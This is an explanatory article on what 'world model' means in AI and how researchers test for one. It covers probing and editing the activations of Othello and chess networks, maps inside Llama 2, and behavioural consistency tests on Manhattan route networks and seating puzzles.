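# Do neural networks have world models? What the term means and how to test for one

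## What "world model" means, and a definition that can be tested

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of the situation a system is dealing with, or of how that situation changes. Engineers build some world models on purpose. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks also form them without being designed to, especially language models, whose basic training consists of predicting text. They disagree about both the evidence and what the term covers.

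One example is a network trained only on written records of Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. A new disc flips every opposing disc that it traps in a line, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. The records list the squares the players chose but not the flips. The network's task is next-token prediction. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one, but here it is a single move. Given the moves so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next move, and training adjusts its internal weights to raise the probability of the move that was actually played. Language models learn from ordinary text in the same way.

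Suppose the trained network nearly always produces legal moves. The facts that decide what is legal, chiefly which discs lie on which squares, make up the world state. The network may work out this state from the list of moves and choose a move accordingly. If so, the state must be present somewhere in the activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. Or the activations may hold only a large stock of heuristics, narrow rules that give the right answer in many cases without representing the whole board. Heuristics can produce good results. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes an image classifier that did well at spotting malignant skin lesions, partly because the malignant ones in its data more often had a ruler in the picture. We can't tell from legal moves alone which kind of network this is, so researchers have looked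 inside a real one, Othello-GPT, to find out.

### What people mean by the term

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality, which let a person try out an action mentally and get some idea of the result before acting. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the San Francisco startup World Labs, traces the phrase "world model" from Craik to the neural-network research of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

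The term acquired a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. There, a world model is a transition model, which predicts the next world state from the current state and an action. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a well-known example for a simple car-racing game. One network compressed each video frame into 32 numbers, z. A second network used z, the agent's action a and its own running memory h to predict a probability distribution over the next frame's numbers, P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ). A controller with only 867 adjustable parameters then chose the steering, acceleration and braking.

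With the compressed frame alone, the controller wobbled around the track and averaged 632 points over 100 trials. When it also received the predictor's memory, it averaged 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The memory holds a summary of earlier frames as well as a forecast, so the improvement may not be due to prediction alone. Ha and Schmidhuber came close to what Craik had in mind with a second game, about dodging fireballs. They trained the controller entirely inside the predictor's imitation of the game, and it still worked in the real one.

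Yann LeCun, the deep-learning pioneer who left Meta to found a company devoted to such systems, uses the term in nearly the same way. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he sums it up as "state, action, next state". He adds that the model should predict an abstract summary of the world that leaves out details nobody could predict, such as the paths of single molecules in a gas. He has also said that the term "is quickly becoming a buzzword", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026).

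Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, usually look for something weaker, a state representation. This is anything inside the network that encodes the current state of the world, whether or not the network can also predict how an action would change that state. Ha and Schmidhuber knew where their world model was because they had built it as a separate part. Nobody builds one into a next-token predictor, so researchers have to search the network to find out whether it has one.

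Companies also apply the label to products that generate video or three-dimensional scenes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which reports no consensus on what a world model is, gives OpenAI's video generator Sora as one example. As of late 2026, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page advertises the company's "most interactive world model yet". World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) uses the term for a generator of images, video and 3D scenes, and gen-ai.news' *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (2026) reports that Nvidia has released open models that generate video in response to actions. Interactive generators predict what follows an action, but good pictures are weak evidence of a consistent world behind them. In the World Labs essay's example, the buildings in a generated drone shot look flawless from above but fall apart when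 someone tries to drive through the city.

### From look-up table to simulator

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, suggests treating whether something is a model as a matter of degree. In a recorded lecture, *Language Models as World Models* (2024), he ranks models of the solar system by the questions a user can answer with them. A written version of the scale, which Mitchell summarises, starts one rung lower, with a look-up table.

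| Model | A question it can answer | Why the model one row up cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Which planet is the largest? (if someone stored the answer) | |
| Map | How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? | Nobody stored this particular answer |
| Orrery, a clockwork model with a crank | When will the planets next stand in a line? | A map shows one fixed arrangement |
| Simulator, which computes the forces | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were five per cent heavier? | The orrery's gears fix the orbits in advance |

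A state representation corresponds roughly to a map. A transition model is at least an orrery, and it reaches the top rung only if it can handle actions far outside the ordinary. The rungs overlap a little. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell likens a representation of the Othello board to an orrery because it can be used to answer questions about a changing position, but it could also be called a map that the network keeps updating. Andreas placed the language models of 2024 between map and orrery, and thought they might move higher with tools or with room to write out intermediate steps.

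At every rung, the user of the model does some of the work. To find the difference between two distances on a map of the solar system, for example, someone has to read off both and subtract. Mitchell points out that nobody really understands what acts as the user when the model is inside a brain or a machine. Any test for a world model inside a network therefore has to limit how much work the reader of the activations may do.

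### The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

The most precise definition available sets such a limit. It comes from *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025). The three Harvard researchers had seen heated debates in which "it's not clear what people are actually arguing about", and they wanted criteria that an experimenter could check. They considered only state representations.

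The definition starts with a world, W. For the game network, W consists of the actual games, played with discs on boards. An observation function, α, turns the world into data, X, which in this case is a written record of the moves. The network is a function, f, that takes X as input and outputs Y, a prediction of the next move. Cutting the network at some layer splits f into two functions. The layers before the cut compute f₁, which turns X into the activations, Z. The layers after the cut compute f₂, which turns Z into Y. So f = f₂∘f₁, which means "apply f₁, then f₂".

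The activations Z contain a world model M if two more functions exist. One of them, φ₁, leads from the world straight to M, a simplified description of the world. In the game, a person looks at the board and notes for each of the 64 squares whether it is black, white or empty. The other function, g, reads M off the activations. In practice g is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. The two routes from W to M must agree:

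φ₁ = g∘f₁∘α

```
       f₁        f₂
   X ─────→  Z ─────→  Y
   ↑         │
 α │         │ g
   │         ↓
   W ─────→  M
       φ₁
```

The 64 entries read directly from the board must match the 64 entries obtained by writing down the moves, running them through the first layers and applying the probe. Real networks rarely match exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation but do not specify how close it must be. They add that a network with an approximate match may be using both a world model and heuristics.

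So far, every network meets the condition and so has a world model of something, because we can pick any function g of the activations and define φ₁ as whatever g∘f₁∘α gives. To prevent this, researchers must choose φ₁ from a class of simple functions that they name beforehand. If the world is mathematical, as in modular addition, they can use an ordinary mathematical standard of simplicity. In other cases, Li and colleagues use descriptions that a person can reasonably understand, often relying on the judgements of human labellers, and they concede that this class is vague.

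The readout g also needs a limit because a large enough probe could compute the board itself. Even if the game network's activations were only a scrambled copy of the move list, the probe could unscramble the list, replay the game and report the board without error. That would show only that the moves determine the board, which was already known, and that the network's first layers had preserved the information. Researchers therefore often restrict g to a weighted sum of the activations (a linear probe) or even to the value of a single neuron. The result then depends on the choice of probe, so the same network may count as having a world model when tested with a two-layer probe but not with a linear one.

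### The sentiment neuron

Li and colleagues illustrate the definition with an older result. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews solely to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

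In the definition's terms, W is the world of reviewers and their feelings, α is the writing and collecting of reviews, X is the text, Z is the activations and Y is the next character. M is the writer's sentiment. A human labeller supplies φ₁ by reading the review and judging its mood. The function g is very simple, since it picks out one number and ignores the rest.

A match of this kind can still be uninteresting, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude such cases. They call a world model *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly from the raw data. Raw data often contain more structure than one would expect. Counts of which words occur near which others already encode, in a roughly linear way, relations such as that between a country and its capital, so finding those relations in a language model proves little about the network. Similarly, a theorem by the mathematician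 Floris Takens shows that 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the dynamics of an n-dimensional physical system. A network given such readings may therefore have done nothing remarkable if its activations mirror the system. As a control, Li and colleagues suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and trying the same kind of readout. If that readout fails, the original match probably depends on what the trained layers learned.

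The sentiment neuron certainly counts as learned if "equally simple" means looking at one byte of the text, because no single byte reveals sentiment. The case is weaker if "equally simple" covers a richer class of functions. The comparison in Radford and colleagues includes a standard linear classifier that uses the words and short phrases in a review. It got 91.87% right, less than half a percentage point behind the neuron. The classifier needed many labelled reviews and the neuron needed only a threshold, but much of what the neuron tracks can evidently be read from words and short phrases.

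*Emergent* means that the same condition holds for the output, so no equally simple function can read M off Y. A network trained to label sentiment has to represent sentiment somewhere, so finding it there is not a discovery. Radford's network only predicted the next character, so its sentiment unit counts as emergent. The word doesn't refer here to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

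A world model can meet both conditions without affecting the output. For example, the later layers might use only one half of the activations while M lies in the other half. For a *causal* world model, Li and colleagues require that M predict some aspect A of the output, which in the example is the sentiment of the generated text. Formally, there must be a function h from Y to A and a function φ₂ from M to A such that h∘f₂ = φ₂∘g. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit at 1 or at −1 while the network generated reviews. At 1 the results included "Best hammock ever!" and at −1 "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, since the negative reviews sometimes contained cheerful sentences, and the paper prints samples without a success rate. The unit also does not determine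 each next character. A world model that determined the whole output would be causally complete, which Li and colleagues think is possible for synthetic tasks but unlikely for ChatGPT.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how special the neuron was. They removed it and found that a sentiment classifier did about as well without it, and perhaps better. A classifier that used 100 random neurons also beat one that used only the sentiment neuron. Radford and colleagues had inferred from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that nearly all the network's information about sentiment was in that one neuron. The information seems instead to have been spread widely, with one neuron carrying an unusually clean copy. The network still meets the definition of having a world model, because g only has to exist and need not be the only readout.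 But a successful probe reveals little about where else a network stores the same fact, or which copy the later layers use.

The last qualifier, *local*, means that a world model works only for some part of the world. The sentiment network was trained only on product reviews, and its creators warned against expecting it to represent the precise content of an image caption. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. If they are right, we can't answer whether a language model has a world model without specifying which part of the world we mean.

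### Actions, and perfect behaviour

M describes a single moment. The definition doesn't require a network to predict how M would change after an action, and Li and colleagues leave that to future work. A network could represent the Othello board perfectly without being able to compute the board after a move nobody has played. That would not be a world model in LeCun's sense, and the definition from the Shanghai AI Laboratory also centres on "state transition processes". Conversely, a world model in LeCun's sense may not meet the definition. Li and colleagues note that in their scheme, a system like Ha and Schmidhuber's is just another network f, which may or may not contain an M.

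Li and colleagues also deny that flawless performance is enough. Tic-tac-toe allows fewer than a million sequences of moves, so a programmer could store each one in a table with the board it produces. The program would never make a mistake, but they find it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game. In their view, the debates are about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will carry over to inputs unlike those in the test; a table gives no output for an input it does not contain.

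The added conditions exclude the table. The program satisfies the bare equation because its output is the board, but for the same reason its world model is not emergent. With linear readouts, the world model is not learned either, because marks in tic-tac-toe never change after a player makes them, so a weighted sum over the list of moves already gives the board. No such sum works in Othello, where discs flip, so Othello is the more informative game for an experiment.

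Behavioural definitions, such as the one Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed in 2024, require only that a network's outputs fit one consistent world, however it computes them, so the tic-tac-toe table would qualify.

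## Evidence from inside the network: reading and changing its internal states

To train a probe on Othello-GPT, researchers run the network on many games. After each move they save the activations at one layer, a list of 512 numbers, together with the true state of the board. They fit a classifier that takes the 512 numbers and predicts the state of one square. A linear probe computes three weighted sums, one each for black, white and empty, and picks the largest. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with a layer between its input and output. Researchers score both kinds on games they did not use for fitting.

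A high probe score may still be weak evidence of a world model. A strong probe may have worked out the state of the game itself by replaying the moves, and the network may never use the information the probe finds.

Control baselines help with the first problem. Researchers can train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. They can also check how well a classifier does with simple features of the input and no network at all. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the second idea into a scale. The floor is the score that the simple features allow, the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and U is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

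U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 0.8 and a ceiling of 1, a probe that scores 0.9 has covered half the gap.

Researchers address the second problem with interventions. In the Othello experiments, they change the network's activations until the probe's output is a different board, then compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on that board.

### Othello-GPT

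Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games between human players. The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, they also trained a copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The copy's error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

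Linear probes did poorly. On the network trained on random games, they misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes lowered the error to 1.7% at the seventh of eight layers, compared with about 26% on random weights.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell recalls that this result did not impress her. Li and colleagues had trained the nonlinear probe, but not the network, to predict the board, so the probe might have been working out the board itself. The comparison with random weights does not fully answer her objection, because training may have taught the network to store the moves in a form that makes the board easier for a probe to work out.

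The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed for one square. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc. If the edited board had nine legal moves, they took the network's top nine predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In a second set of 1,000 positions, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach. There the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No sequence of legal moves leads to such a board, so it is hard to see how activations that held only a list of moves could have represented it.

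A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work after all if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. "Mine" refers to the discs of the player about to move.

| Method | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the likeliest state of each square | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
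| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The labels matter because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can do that. The nonlinear probes of 2022 had therefore computed part of the answer themselves, but probably only this small conversion. The first linear probes failed even though the network represented the board in a form that nobody had tested for, so a failed probe is only weak evidence that a representation is missing.

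This result changed Mitchell's mind. A linear probe is too weak to replay a game, so the network must have worked out the state of the game itself. She and several collaborators tried to disprove the finding and failed.

It has also held up under Garg's stricter comparison. Garg's floor for Othello uses features that record which player placed each disc but ignore all flips. These features give 80% accuracy for black and white, so the linear black/white probe, at 74% in this reanalysis, provides no evidence of a world model. For "mine" and "yours", the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. The network therefore mainly adds the effect of the flips.

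Linear directions also make editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors. *MetaOthello* (2026), which applies the same method to networks trained on several variants of the game, cautions that editing all eight layers at once may be unnecessary. A successful edit shows that the board information can affect the output, but not how much the network normally relies on it.

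Late in the game, the network seems to rely less on its internal board. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a cruder calculation may be enough. Yet edits to the internal board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average. The network apparently combines more than one method of finding legal moves.

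The evidence so far concerns the board at one moment, so it supports a state representation. Two other results give some sign that the network also represents information about moves. Nanda and colleagues found a direction that marks the squares flipped by the latest move, and removing it from one square changed the predictions roughly as expected. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, flipping nothing, and playing out of turn. They have not yet tested whether the network uses this information. Neither result shows that the network works out the board that would follow a move nobody has played, as a transition model would.

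Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Given the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text did not help much and sometimes made things worse. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one network's activations to another's, rather than probing for the board. The mapped activations were 69% to 97% similar to the other network's, which they consider stronger evidence than the earlier probes.

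This evidence looks weaker. The networks being compared had each seen only 20,000 games, and at that stage between 15% and 38% of their predicted moves were illegal. Two networks might also match because they stored the list of moves in similar ways.

### A board computed by local rules

In mid-2024, a group of student researchers in Nanda's training programme studied how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board. They suspected that it adds up many rules, each about a few squares, rather than using a single compact procedure. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes one such rule, in which a neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

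This is a sensible guess because a disc placed on A4 often captures discs along its row, and the discs of the player who has just moved are "yours" to the player about to move. The guess can be wrong when the captured discs lie on a diagonal, and other neurons then have to outweigh it. Some of the rules contradict one another, but their sum is almost always right.

The report renewed Mitchell's doubts. She compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets fairly well by piling circles on circles. She argues that a collection like this is neither abstract nor easy to use for new questions, and that it could not readily be adapted to a 10×10 board. She accepts that the activations encode the board and that the network uses this encoding, but she doubts whether it counts as the kind of model a person would use to think about the game.

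A board computed by heuristics is still a state representation, because the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doesn't limit how the earlier layers compute the activations. It is also unclear what tidier method the network could have used. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer (the type of network used here) can't update a board move by move unless it has about as many layers as the game has moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves. Running many local checks in parallel may be how such a network keeps track of the board.

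Heuristics also appear at the next stage, where the network works out the legal moves from the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the position. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer, a tree at most four questions deep accounted for over 70% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

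They then silenced the neurons tied to one pattern of discs that makes a move to a given square legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern. This happened in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific but far from complete, so the network must also have other mechanisms. Most questions in these trees are about what is on particular squares. Such rules depend on a representation of the board that earlier layers have already computed, so finding them doesn't suggest that the network lacks one.

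The heuristics finding does weaken confidence that the network's representation of the board will stay accurate in unusual games. Because each rule applies to particular squares, a good rule for A4 doesn't guarantee that the network has learned equally good ones for every other square.

### Chess and robot programs

Othello-GPT's clearest results come from the version trained on random games, and the same editing methods worked poorly on the version trained on human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that there had been too few human games. He trained networks to predict the next character in the text records of 16 million online chess games. Linear probes on the larger network correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% when the network had random weights.

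Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%. The unedited figure was low mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. The edit also blurred the network's record of some other pieces, so the directions for different pieces are not fully separate.

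The chess network also represents the skill of the players, a part of the world that isn't shown on the board. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights. Information about skill helps predict the text of a game, since weak and strong players choose different moves. Karvonen then derived a "skill" direction from the activations and added it to them while the network played against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. In games that began with 20 random moves, the network's win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. One explanation is that the random moves had led the network to represent the players as weak and to predict more weak moves.

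*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) adds a better control for the probe. Jin and Rinard trained a network on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the five resulting grids, but never the steps in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the network wrote for new examples were correct.

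Jin and Rinard probed the network as it wrote a program, looking for the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. A linear probe scored 63.2% and the strongest nonlinear one 82.3%. These results don't rule out Mitchell's objection, because the activations might hold only the program's text and the probe might have learned to run it.

To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. Suppose "move" turned the robot left and "turn left" moved it forward. If the activations contained only the program's text, a new probe should learn to run the program under these rules about as well as under the real ones. Probes trained on alternative meanings did worse, so the activations must already reflect the real meanings more than the alternatives. The method lets researchers use nonlinear probes without attributing the whole result to the probe. It does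 not show that the network uses the robot's state to choose the next command.

Jin and Rinard also probed for states that the robot had not reached yet, which comes closer to testing for a transition model. The strongest probe scored 77.3% for the state two commands ahead, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that predicts no change from the current state. That baseline is demanding because it uses the robot's true current state, but the probe beat it by only 1.7 percentage points.

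### Maps inside general language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark extended probing from small, specialised networks to Llama 2, a general language model from Meta. They used linear probes to read dates and the coordinates of named places from its activations. They concluded that such models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models".

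The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but not the conclusion. The probes had placed a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic, and he argued that someone with a real map would not make that mistake. He also pointed to studies from 2009 and 2017 that had extracted rough geography from text with much older techniques. Dallas and Austin turn up together in sentences about Texas, so a program can infer that they are close without having a map. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, suggested choosing a city that the probe puts in the ocean and asking the model how far it is from a correctly placed one. Davis was confident that the answer would not reflect the wrong position, which would mean that the model isn't using the map.

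Some of this criticism applies to the probe more than to the network. The probe may have placed a city in the Atlantic because it is a crude way to read the network's internal states. Davis also complained that the map ran from −180 to 180 degrees of longitude without joining up at the ends, but the probe's output had to be on that scale. His more serious challenge is to test whether the network uses the map, as the interventions on Othello-GPT did for its representation of the board.

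The older text studies raise a different problem, which is that word counts already contain rough geography. For this reason, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite Gurnee and Tegmark's maps as a case that may not meet their "learned" condition. Whether the maps meet it depends on what counts as the raw data. When Llama 2 is given the name of a town, its input is only that name, without any word counts, so the model must have stored the location in its weights during training. But what it stored may be little more than a summary of those counts.

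Garg tested how much a place's name alone reveals about its location. A classifier using only short runs of letters in the name accounted for 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide and 46% within the United States, presumably because spelling reveals language and region. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes accounted for 63% to 77% of the remaining variation, so Llama 2 adds information that is not in the letters.

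The result is different for New York City, where the letters account for 33% of the variation, while the published probes scored 22% on the smaller Llama 2 and 36% on the largest. Borough names and street numbers could explain all of these results. Llama 2 may have a rough map of the world, but these probes give no good reason to believe it has a map of New York.

Garg's other examples are also mixed. Marks and Tegmark had reported a direction in language models' activations that separates true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers reached 97% accuracy on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier that saw only the wording did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the probes detected something more general than wording. By contrast, probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status did no better than a classifier that read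 the conversation. The conversations had been written to reveal those facts, so the probes' high scores don't show whether the model represents them.

Reading a world state from activations therefore carries over from games to general models in some cases, though it can mislead researchers in more ways there. Editing is harder to transfer. In Othello, the rules determine exactly which moves should become legal after a disc changes colour, so researchers can count the model's errors. The equivalent test for Llama 2 would be to change a city's location in its activations and then ask about distances, neighbours and time zones. But the model may have memorised many of those answers as separate facts. If it still gave the old distance from Paris to London after researchers moved Paris, that would show that it does not need the map for this question, but it might still use the map for others.

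## Evidence from behaviour: whether a network's outputs fit one consistent world

Researchers can also test for a world model without examining the network's internals, by checking which continuations it allows after different histories. This avoids most of the doubts about probes. The simplest version is to count how many of the network's predicted next moves are legal, but a high count can be almost no evidence of a world model.

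*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified Connect-4 to show that a model can almost always make legal moves without tracking the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to play in a full column, so the world state is just the number of discs in each column. A model could ignore the game and always give each column a probability of 1/7. On a board with 1,000 rows, a column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs. If every combination is equally likely, the chance that no column is full is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, and any move the model picks is then legal.

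A perfect record of predicting legal next moves would be stronger evidence of a world model than an imperfect one. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible history also gets every longer continuation right.

### The compression and distinction tests

A better test follows from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s. The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, known as deterministic finite automata. If two states in such a world really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may have to be long. For example, two Connect-4 boards without a full column allow the same seven moves, and the difference between them matters only once a column fills up.

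In the compression test, researchers take two histories that end in the same world state. They let the network generate continuations after one history and check whether it also allows them after the other. In the distinction test, the two histories end in different states, and they check whether the continuations the network allows after each history differ in the ways the states require. The network allows a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above some threshold, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1%.

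In symbols, let L(q) be the set of legal continuations from state q, and N(s) the set the network allows after history s. Compression requires N(s₁) = N(s₂) whenever s₁ and s₂ end in the same state. For distinction, let B be the set of sequences that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ at their last move. The main score is recall, the share of B that the network also allows after s₁ but not after s₂:

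recall = |B ∩ (N(s₁) \ N(s₂))| / |B|

Precision, a companion score, is the share of the network's distinctions between the two histories that are real. The model that ignores the Connect-4 board treats all histories alike, so it scores perfectly on compression but has a recall of zero, which is why researchers need both tests.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The training data did not include the true map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Another trained on 31 million "noisy" routes, which were the shortest after the researchers had added random delays to the streets. A third trained on 91 million random walks.

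For pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest. Nearly all turns were legal, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from the activations. The results of the new tests were less favourable.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 50% detours |
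|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The random-walk network always passed the compression test when the researchers compared only the next turn. Its score fell to 0.50 when they compared whole continuations, so the inconsistencies appear further along the route.

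The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a turn matched no real street. The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether a few errors could explain this, the researchers corrupted real routes at the same error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The maps depend on assumptions, though. The algorithm had to fit every route to one fixed set of streets, and it failed on 1,987 of the random-walk network's 6,400 routes.

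For the detours, the researchers replaced some of the network's chosen turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. They present the results as showing the practical harm of an incoherent map. That fits the shortest-route network, whose share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when only 1% of turns were detours. It doesn't fit the random-walk network, which still produced 97% valid routes when half the turns were detours and 74% when three-quarters were. When the researchers instead made each detour the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, those figures fell to 93% and 51%. So a network can fail half of the compression tests and imply a map full of impossible streets, yet still navigate very well.

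The distinction test may also underrate networks trained on shortest routes. Such a network should give a low probability to a legal turn that wastes time, but the test treats this as a sign that it hasn't learned the street. The detours are better evidence of a gap in what the networks had learned, because the networks produced turns that did not exist. We can't tell whether the random walks helped because they were more varied or because there were so many of them. The random-walk network was also much larger than the shortest-route one, though no larger than the one trained on noisy routes.

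### Othello, seating puzzles and the choice of threshold

The two versions of Othello-GPT scored very differently on the same tests. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. With 10% random detours, 97% of the first version's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the second's. Interventions had also worked much better on the first version, though it had been trained on far more games.

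Vafa and colleagues then gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. When the clues settled who sat where, GPT-4 was always right. But it scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. The researchers write that no model scored above 0.4 for compression, but their table gives Qwen 1.5 (110B) 0.53. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

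The scores also depend on the probability threshold. For the random-walk network, compression was 0.16 at a threshold of 10% and 0.99 at one in a million, where distinction recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that none of the networks has a coherent map at any threshold. But at one in 10,000, the random-walk network scored 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for recall, which is much closer to a coherent map than the main result suggests.

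A more basic limit is that the tests need a complete set of states and rules. Street maps and board games have one, but nobody can list every sentence that could validly follow the first chapter of a novel.

### Setting traps in chess

The test in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) requires only a way to check whether a move is legal, so it needs neither the threshold nor the finite automaton. An opponent program plays White and makes only legal moves, while the network plays Black and always makes the move it rates most probable. The opponent wins if the network makes an illegal move. The opponent's best strategy was to try each legal move and choose the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

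The study covered 24 chess networks, trained on six sets of games with four training methods. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. In the trap games, all 24 could be led into illegal moves. The network trained to predict the next move in 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of them. A network trained the same way on 16 million human games failed in a little under 40%, but that figure rose to 67% when the games began with 20 random moves and 86% when they began with 60. It had apparently failed less often at first because its own sensible moves kept the game in positions similar to those it was trained on.

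A single illegal move proves that a network's outputs don't always follow the rules, but not that the network lacks a model of the board, since people who understand chess sometimes overlook a check too. Even a player whose moves are legal 99.8% of the time has a 14% chance of making at least one illegal move over 75 moves. Some networks failed when a game ran past 150 moves, the longest they had seen in training, which may have more to do with length than with the rules. The rise in illegal moves after random openings is harder to explain away, because the rules are the same in an unusual position.

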